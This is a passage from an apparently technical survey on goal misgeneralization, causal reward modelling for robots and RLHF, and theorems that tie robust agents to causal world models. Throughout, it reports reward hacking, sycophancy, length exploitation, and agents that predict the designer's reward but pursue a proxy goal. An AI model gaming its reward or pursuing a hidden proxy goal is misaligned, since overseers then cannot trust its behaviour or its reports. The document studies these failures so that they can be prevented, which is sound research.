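A learner that can change the environment avoids this limit. CRED, a method for robots, keeps a range of possible rewards and plans the best episode under each. It then searches for an environment in which a person's choice between two of these episodes would be most informative. In the corridor, a learner unsure whether the person cares about the coin or cell 5 could imagine the coin in cell 1 and ask whether the person prefers an episode that ends in cell 1 or one that ends in cell 5.

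In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested the method with 25 people, whom they told which preference to express, such as not carrying coffee over electronics. Each person answered six questions per task. The learned reward had a median correlation with the true reward of 0.97 in the coffee task and 0.78 in a delivery task. With random episodes in random environments, the medians were 0.75 and 0.57, although the difference in the coffee task wasn't statistically significant. CRED assumes that reward is a weighted sum of known features, so it doesn't have to learn the variables or the form of the mechanism.

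A person can also edit the scene. Suppose someone drags a robot arm away from a laptop with a cup beside it. The arm moves away from both objects, so the correction doesn't reveal which one matters. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) instead holds the robot's motion fixed while a person moves the laptop. This is an intervention on the laptop's position, so nothing else can explain the change.

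None of their models could separate the laptop from the cup using corrections to the robot's motion. Using edits to the scene, a model given hand-built relations between the arm and each object learned roughly the right preference, but two models that had to learn those relations marked too large an area as forbidden. The study is small, and the researchers made the edits themselves. In principle, editing the scene could also correct a wrong mechanism. For example, someone could move the patient's head until the spoon was behind it, which would give the reward model an example from the side it had rarely encountered.

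### Giving reasons for a preference

A person could also explain their choice. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, trained reward models on simulated tasks in which a robot should handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube in each task always had the same colour, and the test swapped the colours.

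Their method, ReCouPLe, converts the reason "the cube is larger" into a vector ψ and each episode into a vector φ. It splits φ into a part that points along ψ and a remainder:

φ_∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ  and  φ_⊥ = φ − φ_∥

Training requires the first part to explain the preference. In the stricter version of the method, it also pushes the reward from the remainder to be equal for both episodes. These are the accuracies after the colours were swapped, averaged over three runs:

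| Task and input | One task, no reasons | Two tasks, no reasons | Two tasks, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, measured positions | 54.0% | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Place, measured positions | 83.0% | 82.0% | 94.0% |
| Pick, images | 16.7% | 16.7% | 70.7% |
| Push, images | 61.0% | 67.3% | 98.7% |

An accuracy of 16.7% is far worse than guessing, which suggests that the image model was mostly choosing by colour. Policies trained on the ReCouPLe rewards also succeeded more often in the swapped scenes.

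Combining tasks probably matters as much as the wording of the reason. The larger cube was red in Pick but blue in Place and Push. Within one task, the model could have matched the phrase "the cube is larger" to a colour, but no single colour would work across all three. The reasons were also synthetic and reliable, whereas real people may give vague or mistaken ones.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses language to select variables, though it learns from demonstrations instead of comparisons. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marks which of 19 measurements matter. Training then adds noise to the others and penalises the reward model if its output changes. On a real robot arm, this reduced regret by 44.8% compared with a reward model that simply took the instruction as an input. The method addresses reliance on the wrong variables,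 but in Feeding it would presumably keep the spoon's position relative to the mouth, so the signed error would remain.

### When success rises along with the wrong behaviour

Low success rates made the failures in Tien and colleagues' experiments easy to notice. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, describe a failure that rising success can hide. They trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images against an instruction. The policy opened the middle drawer more often, but it also opened the upper drawer instead more often:

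| Training reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| True task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |
| Robometer on edited images | +14.1 points | +1.9 points |

On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on true completion.

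The reward model, Robometer, favoured the robot's mistake of opening the wrong drawer, so the behaviour only looks like goal misgeneralization when the robot does it skilfully. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. Most other failures made little progress and scored low, which raised the overall accuracy. Opening the wrong drawer therefore scored better than most failures, and training shifted the policy from doing very little to opening either drawer.

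In the last row's edited images of each attempt, every object that the instruction doesn't name appears in its original place. Opening the upper drawer therefore doesn't show in the images and earns no credit. This fix needs no extra labels, but it only removes the influence of the wrong object. It wouldn't correct a reward that depends on the right object in the wrong way, such as one that keeps rising as the spoon moves past the mouth.

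## Do causal reward models for language models remove the errors?

Developers also use preference learning to train language models, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the answer they prefer from each pair. Developers usually fine-tune the language model on good example answers first. The reward model is often a copy of this fine-tuned model with a new last layer that outputs a score instead of text.

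### Length and agreement as correlates

People may favour longer answers because they associate length with completeness, and they may favour answers that agree with them. A reward model fitted to their choices can learn to reward length itself, or agreement even when the user is wrong (sycophancy). *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that more data of the same kind won't help, because the new comparisons contain the same correlations.

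Training a language model against such a reward model can amplify even a slight bias toward longer answers, much as training led Tien and colleagues' robot arm to spin. If a reward model gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.001 points per word, a wrong answer of 1,300 words scores higher (1.3) than a correct answer of 150 words (1.15).

The usual training objective limits this by charging the model for changing:

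E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, and π_ref is the fine-tuned model it started from. The KL term measures how far π's answers have drifted from π_ref's, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The penalty applies equally to drift towards correct answers and drift towards long ones.

### Counterfactual invariance

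Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a precise meaning to the idea that an attribute shouldn't matter. Let Z be the irrelevant attribute, and let X(z) be the text we would have seen if Z had been z, with everything else that Z doesn't affect held fixed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

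For example, a reward model is invariant to a flattering opening if every answer would have received the same score without it.

Nobody can check this directly on ordinary data, because we see each text in only one version. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive a weaker condition that data can test. It depends on the direction of causation:

- Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful after reading it, so the text causes the label. If a hidden common cause links the label to Z, an invariant predictor's output must be statistically independent of Z.
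- A film reviewer writes text to explain a star rating, so the label causes the text. The output must then be independent of Z among reviews with the same rating.

A predictor generally can't satisfy both conditions at once, and choosing the wrong one can backfire. In an experiment with Amazon reviews where the label caused the text, a penalty based on the first condition made the classifier more sensitive to the irrelevant attribute.

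Independence is necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient. Suppose a reward model gives these scores to equally good answers, with and without the phrase "Yes, you are right":

| | With the phrase | Without the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| History answer | 1 | 0 |
| Science answer | 0 | 1 |

If the two subjects are equally common and the phrase appears equally often in both, half the scores are 1 and half are 0, both with the phrase and without it. The scores are therefore statistically independent of the phrase, even though adding or removing it changes every score.

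Independence can also hold in the training data and fail elsewhere, because the data may lack some values of Z. If no training answer is longer than 500 words, we can't infer from independence how the model will score a 2,000-word answer, which reinforcement learning might produce.

### Penalising a named attribute

Wang and colleagues use the independence condition to train reward models. Unlike invariant risk minimization, their method needs only one training environment, but somebody has to name the attribute and measure it. For length, it works like this:

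1. Sort the training answers into bins by length.
2. Compare the reward model's internal representations of the answers in each pair of bins. The measure of difference, maximum mean discrepancy, is 0 when two bins have the same distribution.
3. Add up the differences, multiply the total by a constant λ, and add the result to the ordinary preference loss.

The "unconditional" version compares all the answers in each bin, while the "conditional" version compares preferred answers only with preferred ones and rejected answers only with rejected ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence is necessary but not sufficient for real invariance, but they hope it will guide the model in that direction.

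The sycophancy test used 1,727 examples in which a user asks a question and tentatively suggests the correct answer. The phrase "Yes, you are right." was added to the preferred answer with 80% probability and to the rejected answer with 20%. Llama-3 8B was then trained against each reward model and gave 50 answers to every test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts, compared with 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one.

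This is less impressive than it looks, because a prompt counts only if all 50 answers contain the phrase. If each answer independently had a 97% chance of containing it, all 50 would do so for only about 22% of prompts, so the phrase could still be very common. The user's suggestion was correct, which made the phrase true, so the experiment measured a verbal habit rather than a willingness to endorse mistakes.

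Another experiment used reviews in which every positive example mentioned a particular concept, such as price. These results are for the language models after reinforcement learning. Accuracy is for reviews that mention the concept, and a bias of 0 is best:

| Concept and dataset | Ordinary: accuracy, bias | Conditional: accuracy, bias | Unconditional: accuracy, bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price (Yelp) | 71.47%, 18.88 | 99.04%, 0.52 | 98.35%, 6.86 |
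| Music (IMDB) | 73.98%, 13.49 | 55.73%, 2.86 | 88.35%, 9.52 |
| Size (Amazon) | 54.08%, −4.05 | 85.87%, −2.37 | 53.26%, −1.58 |

Both penalties reduced the bias in all three rows, but the conditional penalty sharply lowered accuracy on IMDB, while the unconditional penalty barely changed accuracy on Amazon. A developer would have to find out which penalty suits the data, as Veitch and colleagues' theory suggests.

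In the length experiment, the researchers trained models on the Alpaca dataset. Models trained with either penalty generally had higher win rates against the fine-tuned model than those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

### Splitting the representation in two

It's hard to list every correlate in advance. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, propose a method, CausalRM, that doesn't require a list. It takes the language model's internal summary of a prompt and answer, h, and splits it into a "causal" part, z^c, with 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part, z^nc, with 512. Several components then train together:

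- A reward head predicts people's choices from z^c alone.
- A decoder reconstructs h from both parts, so that the split doesn't simply lose information.
- An adversary tries to predict people's choices from z^nc. The encoder learns to make it fail, by receiving the adversary's training signal with the sign reversed.
- Two further penalties limit how much information each part can hold.

The gap in this design is that the adversary pushes out of z^nc anything that predicts people's choices, including mere correlates. If people preferred longer answers in the training data, the adversary would push length out of z^nc, and the decoder would encourage z^c to store it. The main pressure in the other direction is the limit on z^c, which favours dropping features that add little to the prediction. Yang and colleagues prove that the causal part is recoverable, up to a reversible transformation, under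 certain conditions on the data, but they also say that recovering true causal mechanisms from purely observational preferences remains an open problem in general.

CausalRM nevertheless did well in tests. One test grouped correct maths solutions by length and measured how much the average score varied between groups. The standard deviation was 0.03 for CausalRM and 0.13 without the adversary, so the adversary helped, even if the objective doesn't fully explain why. Two methods designed to target length did worse than CausalRM. ODIN, which gives length its own part of the reward, had a standard deviation of 0.12, and Wang and colleagues' penalty had 0.09. Changing a solution's final answer, which determines its quality, moved CausalRM's score more than the scores of the other general-purpose reward models.

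In a test of sycophantic phrasing, the researchers put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. They then tested the models on comparisons with the phrase added at random. An ordinary reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than after training on clean data, while CausalRM was 1.7 points less accurate. The test covered only reward models, and the phrase is a stock opening that doesn't endorse any of the user's beliefs.

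For maths, Yang and colleagues also trained language models against the reward models. GoalRM trains its representation to separate preferred from rejected answers, and InfoRM limits the information in the representation without splitting it. Each cell gives the average for familiar kinds of problem, then for new ones:

| Reward model | Accuracy of the reward model | Final-answer accuracy of the trained language model |
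|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | – | 66.9%, 80.0% |
| Ordinary | 67.9%, 83.0% | 67.8%, 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3%, 82.2% | 72.5%, 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1%, 82.5% | 48.0%, 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1%, 85.6% | 74.0%, 89.6% |

As in Tien and colleagues' experiments, a reward model's accuracy poorly predicted the behaviour of the language model trained on it. InfoRM was at most 1.8 points less accurate than the ordinary reward model, but the language model trained on it got far fewer problems right and had started to produce truncated solutions without the required box around the final answer. GoalRM was slightly less accurate than the ordinary reward model on new problems but produced a much better language model. GoalRM has no causal split, yet it came within 1.5 points of CausalRM, so most of the improvement over ordinary training didn't depend on the split.

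Qwen3-Max, another language model, judged the trained models' answers in open-ended dialogue. On familiar kinds of prompt, the CausalRM-trained model beat the ordinarily trained model in 54.8% of comparisons and lost in 12.1%. It beat the GoalRM-trained model in 42.3% and lost in 16.1%. Two other judge models also favoured CausalRM overall, though language-model judges may share some of the biases in question.

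### Training on edited answers

A third approach supplies some of the missing counterfactuals by having a language model rewrite answers. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, call their version CROME. They began with about 60,000 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash names five attributes that should determine quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
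2. It rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The better version counts as preferred.
3. The researchers take pairs of answers, both original and edited, and attach them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so the pair counts as a tie.
4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model finds difficult, and train on these together with the originals.

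If Δ is the difference between two scores, the loss for a tie is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)). The loss is lowest, at about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to about 1.13 when they differ by 2. Suppose an answer about why the sky is blue is longer and better formatted than another. Under a question about boiling eggs, the reward model has to learn that neither advantage is worth anything by itself.

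These are accuracies for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B that read both answers and pick one. RRM is an earlier method that trains on answers borrowed from other questions:

| | UltraFeedback (held out) | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.55% | 81.22% | 59.97% |
| RRM | 75.20% | 82.54% | 64.68% |
| CROME | 74.02% | 87.84% | 72.71% |

RewardBench contains new comparisons about chat, safety and reasoning. reWordBench, which the researchers reconstructed because nobody had released it, alters those comparisons in ways that mostly preserve meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. CROME is less accurate on UltraFeedback, as we'd expect from a reward model that has stopped using correlates that still predict preferences there, although the difference is small.

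CROME needs a list of causes, though not a list of correlates, and its results depend on the model that makes the edits. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B made them, CROME's lead over RRM on reWordBench fell from 8.0 points to 3.2. If the editing model treated agreement with the user as a mark of quality, CROME would train the reward model to score it higher.

Srivastava and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B write a set of answers to each prompt and used each reward model to select one. They didn't train a language model against these reward models. With 32 answers per prompt, GPT-4 preferred CROME's selection 44.79% of the time and the ordinary reward model's selection 21.88% of the time.

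The safety results show what happens as selection gets stronger. For harmful requests, the table gives the share of chosen answers that complied:

| Answers to choose from | Ordinary | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.76% | 32.47% | 32.18% |
| 8 | 38.49% | 38.24% | 36.42% |
| 32 | 42.11% | 41.70% | 39.39% |

All three reward models chose harmful answers more often when they had more answers to choose from. CROME reduced the increase from about 9 points to 7, so something other than harmlessness was still raising the scores.

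### Sometimes length does cause quality

An answer can be better because it is longer, but these methods treat length as only a correlate of quality. Veitch and colleagues give the example of an enthusiastic reviewer who writes a longer, more detailed review, which is more helpful to readers. They prove that the best counterfactually invariant predictor ignores any part of the text that the unwanted attribute influences, even if that part is useful in every setting. A reward model fully invariant to length couldn't give credit for the details that the extra length made possible.

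The unconditional penalty has this problem too. Suppose 80% of long answers and 40% of short ones are correct. A reward model that scored correctness perfectly would give long answers higher scores on average, so the penalty would push it away from the right scores. The conditional penalty is milder because it doesn't compare preferred answers with rejected ones.

CROME handles this better in principle. When an edit adds a missing explanation, it also adds words, and the longer answer is still labelled as preferred. But CROME also pairs the two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, which trains the reward model not to value the words alone. The reward model could still learn to ignore length only in irrelevant answers and go on rewarding it elsewhere. Srivastava and colleagues' theoretical guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that causal attributes never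 affect spurious ones, and they often affect length.

### A correct score can still teach the wrong goal

Yang and colleagues treat reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward, as another name for goal misgeneralization. But a better reward model only removes the incentive to exploit those flaws, and goal misgeneralization can remain.

In Wang and colleagues' sycophancy prompts, the user's suggestion is always correct. If a perfect reward model scored only the truth of each answer, a language model that always agreed with the user would get full marks, and so would one that tried to answer correctly. The same problem arises in the corridor where the coin is always in cell 5. To distinguish these models, training would have to include users who are wrong. The reward model would then have to be correct, because one that rewarded agreement would give high scores to answers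 that repeated the users' mistakes.

An invariant reward model may not even remove a habit that the language model already has. The exact solution to the training objective above is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned model had already learned the phrase "Yes, you are right" from the preferred answers. If a reward model ignored the phrase, two answers that differed only in that phrase would get the same score, and their relative probability would stay what it was in the fine-tuned model. The reward model therefore would not train the model to use the phrase more or to stop using it.

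Srivastava and colleagues used the reward model to choose among N answers, which avoids part of the problem because the reward model is still used when the system answers. If a user is wrong and at least one candidate answer points this out, a correct reward model can select it. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the language model usually answers without the reward model, so its behaviour depends on what it learned from its training prompts.

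## Must a robust agent already have a causal world model?

Most of the methods so far try to build causal structure into an agent or its reward model. But an agent that copes with enough changes may have to learn a causal model whatever its architecture. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a version of this claim in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*.

The mathematician Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates the idea with a thermostat. If someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will chill the room, because it responds to every drop in temperature with more cooling. A controller that kept working after such changes would have to track what its signals now did.

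Richens and Everitt point out that the "good regulator theorem" of 1970 shows only that some optimal controller responds deterministically to the state of the system it controls, and that response could be trivial. Their own result is more precise than this theorem, which people often cite as proof that every good controller must model its system.

### A causal diagram with a decision in it

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with added nodes for an agent's decisions and for the utility that measures its success. Take a doctor who has to treat one of two infections. The diagram has five nodes:

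- Exposure: whether the patient drank contaminated water
- Infection: A or B
- Test: the result of an imperfect test for the infection
- Treatment: the doctor's decision, A or B
- Utility: 1 if the treatment matches the infection, otherwise 0

Arrows run from exposure to infection, from infection to the test, and from both infection and treatment to utility. An arrow from the test to treatment means the doctor sees the result before deciding. Exposure, infection and the test are all ancestors of utility, but the test affects utility only through the doctor's decision, because changing the result wouldn't change the infection.

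The theorems concern local interventions, which change a variable by a fixed rule that depends only on that variable's own value. Examples are preventing all exposure, swapping infections A and B, and moving an object two places to the right. Moving the coin in the corridor is a local intervention, and so is hiding an observation, such as the test result. A mixture of interventions applies one of several at random, with set probabilities.

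### Three theorems

Richens and Everitt prove the following:

1. Suppose we know an agent's optimal policy under every mixture of local interventions. For almost all causal influence diagrams that meet two conditions, these policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities for all the ancestors of utility.
2. If the policies aren't optimal but have a regret of at most δ, they determine an approximate causal model. Each of its probabilities is within γ(δ) of the true one, where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows linearly while δ is small. The approximate graph may omit weak causal links.
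3. In the other direction, a causal model that includes all common causes is enough to find an optimal policy under any soft intervention, for any utility that depends on its variables. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, by at most ε, it still yields policies whose regret grows linearly with ε.

The first condition is that the agent's decision doesn't affect any part of the environment that utility depends on. The second is that no single policy is best for every distribution of the environment's variables.

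"Almost all" excludes diagrams that depend on a numerical coincidence. For example, a variable might change the spread of an outcome but not its average. If only the average matters to the decision, the agent's choices can't reveal that variable.

### Reading a probability off a choice

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose that 70% of patients have infection A without exposure and 10% have it with exposure, the probabilities in a worked example by Ceriscioli and Mohan, in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*. An observer doesn't know these figures but knows the utility and can see which treatment an optimal doctor chooses. The observer hides the test result and then takes these steps:

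1. Prevent exposure. The doctor chooses treatment A.
2. Find an intervention that makes the doctor choose treatment B instead. Giving every patient infection B will do.
3. Mix the two. With probability q, prevent exposure, and otherwise give the patient infection B. Tell the doctor what q is.
4. Vary q and note where the doctor's choice switches.

Under this mixture, the patient has infection A with probability 0.7q, so the treatments succeed at these rates:

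| q | Treatment A | Treatment B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 | B |
| 5/7 (about 0.714) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.37 | A |

The observer sees the switch at 5/7. At that point the two treatments must be equally good, so the unknown probability times 5/7 equals 0.5, and the unknown probability is 0.7. The observer can also estimate the switching point by drawing q at random. In 1,000 draws, the doctor should choose treatment B about 714 times.

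Next, the observer exposes every patient. The doctor now prefers treatment B, so the observer mixes this intervention with giving patients infection A. The doctor switches treatments at 5/9, which means that 90% of exposed patients have infection B and 10% have infection A. Exposure changes the probability of infection A from 0.7 to 0.1, so it must be a cause of infection.

In larger diagrams, the observer also holds the other variables fixed to separate direct causes from indirect ones. The proof first identifies the direct causes of utility, then their causes, and so on. The doctor's choices eventually reveal relations among variables that neither the doctor nor the observer can see.

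If the doctor isn't optimal, the switching point is less informative. With a regret of up to 0.05, the doctor could switch anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, so the observer's estimate could be from 0.67 to 0.74. With a regret of up to 0.01, the estimate would be between 0.693 and 0.707. If exposure had lowered the probability only from 0.70 to 0.69, the choices of a doctor with a regret of up to 0.05 might not reveal the link at all.

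### What the theorems assume

The observer must know the utility, and it must stay the same throughout. The first two theorems don't cover changes to the goal.

They also assume that the agent knows which intervention has occurred. This doesn't weaken the conclusion, because an agent that copes with unannounced changes could also cope with announced ones by ignoring the announcement. The unannounced case therefore requires all the knowledge that the announced case does.

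The range of changes is more demanding. A binary variable has four local interventions (leave it alone, flip it, set it to 0 or set it to 1), so ten binary variables allow more than a million combinations (4¹⁰), not counting mixtures of interventions. The agent has to do well under all of them, including changes to variables it can't observe. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes would still reveal some causal knowledge, but less than the full model.

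The theorems assume that no single policy is always best, and the corridor shows why this assumption matters. If we treat the choice of an end as one decision and let the agent see the coin, going to the coin's end is the best policy however often the coin is at each end. The theorems therefore don't apply, and an agent could follow this policy without knowing where coins usually are or what determines their position.

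Even where the theorems apply, they establish only that the agent's choices contain the same information as a causal model. Levine notes that they don't show whether or how the agent represents that model internally. A lookup table that listed the right treatment for every mixture would satisfy the theorems, even though none of its entries would be the number 0.7.

Richens and Everitt present their result as a justification for causal representation learning, since any method that achieves this much robustness must learn a causal model. But an ordinary network that became robust enough would also have learned a causal model, possibly in a form nobody could read. The result therefore supports the aim of learning causal structure more than any special method for doing so.

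The theorems also imply limits on what training can achieve. As with storks and births, a learner with data from only one distribution can't tell whether X causes Y or Y causes X without further assumptions. But it would need to know this to predict Y from X well after interventions on either variable. Even unlabeled data from the changed setting can help. For example, if intervening on Y changes the distribution of X, then Y causes X. Changing the learner's architecture doesn't remove the need for such data or assumptions.

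### When decisions change the environment

The 2024 theorems assume that decisions don't affect the environment, which excludes most reinforcement learning. An agent playing a game, for example, changes its situation with almost every move. According to *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026), this assumption restricts the theorems to a very limited set of tasks. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extended the result to "mediated" decisions, which affect utility through the environment.

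In one of their examples, an agent sees the month and decides whether to turn on a sprinkler. The month affects whether it rains, and both rain and the sprinkler affect whether the grass is wet. Utility is higher when the grass is wet and lower when the sprinkler is used, so the decision affects utility both directly and through the grass.

The method still uses switching points, but the observer needs more prior knowledge. In their workshop paper, Ceriscioli and Mohan assume that the observer already knows the causal links around the decision and the probabilities for everything the decision directly affects. In the sprinkler example, the observer would have to know how rain and the sprinkler wet the grass. The observer could then learn from the agent's choices how likely rain is in each month. An earlier version, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), covered only optimal agents,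 and Ceriscioli and Mohan were still extending it to agents with low regret.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) vary the agent's goal instead of its environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which state it is in and get from any state to any other. A goal, such as reaching one state and then another, can have up to n steps and include alternatives. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible.

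The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. For n greater than 1, the error has this bound:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.7, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.068. If δ is 0.9, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but the error is still at most 0.065 when n is 1,001. An agent that pursues long goals therefore needs an accurate model even if it often fails. But Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the next state, its policy gives no useful bound on the transition probabilities.

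This world model is narrower than the causal model in the 2024 theorems. It predicts what the agent's actions do in an unchanged environment, but doesn't identify separate variables and mechanisms. The corridor agent can't move the coin, so it can't get from a state with the coin in cell 5 to one with it in cell 1. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a corridor that includes both coin positions.

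The method used by Richens and colleagues recovers a model from a policy and a goal. Planning produces a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a model and a policy. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent competently pursues whatever goal it receives, an assumption that fails in goal misgeneralization.

Two later papers relax other assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that can't see the full state. This has limits, because if every state looked the same to the agent, its best policy might not depend on the transition probabilities. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) obtains a related result for partly observed environments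 that reset after each episode. Its method recovers a model of what the agent will observe.

### Competence at some things and not others

Real agents are rarely competent at everything. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that this is unavoidable for a large class of imperfect agents. If an agent isn't optimal, chooses its actions based only on its current state and goal, and always makes the same choice in the same situation, then for any limit δ below 1, its failure rate will exceed δ on some sufficiently long goal.

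They therefore examine one transition at a time. Suppose a robot's step forward succeeds with probability 0.7. The experimenters let the robot choose between two goals, exactly r successes in ten tries or exactly r + 1, and its first action shows its choice. An optimal robot prefers seven successes to either six or eight, because seven is the most likely number. From these choices, the method estimates the probability of success as (7 + 0.5)/11, or about 0.68.

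For an agent with a failure rate δ below 0.5 on the goals that test this transition, the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Maximum goal length n | Richens and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.216 | 0.078 |
| 101 | 0.068 | 0.032 |
| 1,001 | 0.022 | 0.027 |

The newer bound is much tighter for short goals, but its second term doesn't shrink as goals get longer. In practice, the method also requires somebody to know a transition's true probability already, because it certifies the transition by checking the agent's choices against that probability.

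The agents in the goal misgeneralization experiments are probably better described as partially competent. The CoinRun agents could get past obstacles in new levels, which suggests that they had learned something accurate about obstacles but doesn't show what they had learned about coins.

### The same model can serve opposite goals

Suppose a second doctor wants to keep patients ill. Without exposure, this doctor chooses treatment B because it cures only 30% of patients. Under the first mixture above, the second doctor also switches at q = 5/7, but in the opposite direction. An observer who knew the second doctor's goal would recover the same probability, 0.7, from it. Both doctors need an accurate causal model, and the third theorem implies that both could use the same one.

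Goal misgeneralization, by definition, involves an agent that stays competent. If an agent competently pursues a proxy goal under a wide enough range of shifts, and the theorems' other conditions hold, then the theorems apply with the proxy as its utility, so the agent must also have a causal model. Having a causal model therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent has the intended goal rather than another one.

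A missing variable could be more informative. The theorems require a model only of the ancestors of the utility that the agent pursues, and an agent heading for cell 5 has no use for the coin's position. Experimenters who found that a corridor agent kept no information about the coin could therefore conclude that it wasn't seeking the coin. If it did keep this information, they would still have to work out what the agent used it for. Watching the agent might not settle that question, because the same behaviour can fit many pairings of a model with a goal, as Levine points out.

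## Why does a correct world model leave the goal open?

If the same behaviour can fit many pairings of a world model with a goal, an agent could have a perfect causal model and still pursue the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a version of this in a lemma about goal misgeneralization in general, though most of the paper is about getting AI systems to answer questions honestly.

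### Goals with the same optimal policies

The paper represents the environment as a causal influence diagram and distribution shifts as interventions on it. An agent is "robustly capable" on a set of distributions if its policy is optimal under every one of them. Let U be the training objective, Ũ another utility function, and S the set of training distributions. The paper gives these definitions:

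- **Goal-environment ambiguity.** The training environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ if they have the same set of optimal policies under every distribution in S.
- **Substantial divergence.** Ũ substantially diverges from U if, under some intervention, every policy that is optimal for Ũ is very suboptimal for U.
- **Goal misgeneralization.** An agent misgeneralizes if it is robustly capable for U on S, but on some new distributions it is robustly capable for a different utility function and very suboptimal for U.

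This is an idealised form of Shah and colleagues' definition, because real agents are rarely optimal for anything. They also set no threshold for "very suboptimal".

Lemma 1 concerns a training method that may output any agent that is robustly capable for U on S. If the training environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the method may output an agent that misgeneralizes. The proof is short:

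1. Take an agent that is optimal for Ũ under every possible intervention and has a correct causal model of the environment.
2. Because of the ambiguity, its policies on S are optimal for U too. The training method may therefore output this agent.
3. Because of the divergence, there is an intervention under which every optimal policy for Ũ is very suboptimal for U. The agent follows one of those policies there.

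The correct causal model in step 1 is a plausible addition, since an agent this robust must have one under the conditions of Richens and Everitt's theorems. But the lemma shows only that a method could produce such an agent, not how likely it is to do so.

### Predicting the reward and walking away from it

In the corridor, let U be 10 for touching the coin and Ũ be 10 for reaching cell 5. The coin is always in cell 5 during training, so the two have the same optimal policies. Now take two agents with the same correct world model, one pursuing U and the other Ũ:

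| Coin's cell | Reward both predict for going left | Reward both predict for going right | Agent pursuing the coin | Agent pursuing cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Goes right | Goes right |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | Goes left | Goes right |

With the coin in cell 1, the second agent predicts that going left pays 10 and goes right anyway. It has made no error about the world, because the designer's reward is one more thing it can predict and not what it pursues. Testing its predictions wouldn't reveal the problem, since both agents would give the same answers. (An agent trained only with the coin in cell 5 would need some other source for these predictions, such as a written description of the game.)

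If S included a distribution with the coin sometimes in cell 1, the two goals would have different optimal policies and the lemma would no longer apply. Even then, training would rule out the proxy goal only if the agent were exactly optimal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem implies that when informative episodes are rare, training that stops slightly short of the optimum can still leave the proxy goal in place.

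The second agent could also use a much poorer world model, because it doesn't need a variable for the coin to pursue cell 5 robustly. An agent that walks away from the coin may therefore represent it accurately or not at all, and these cases need different remedies. A causal representation would add the coin variable to an agent that lacks it, but wouldn't help an agent that already represents the coin and ignores it.

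### Does the maze agent represent cheese it doesn't pursue?

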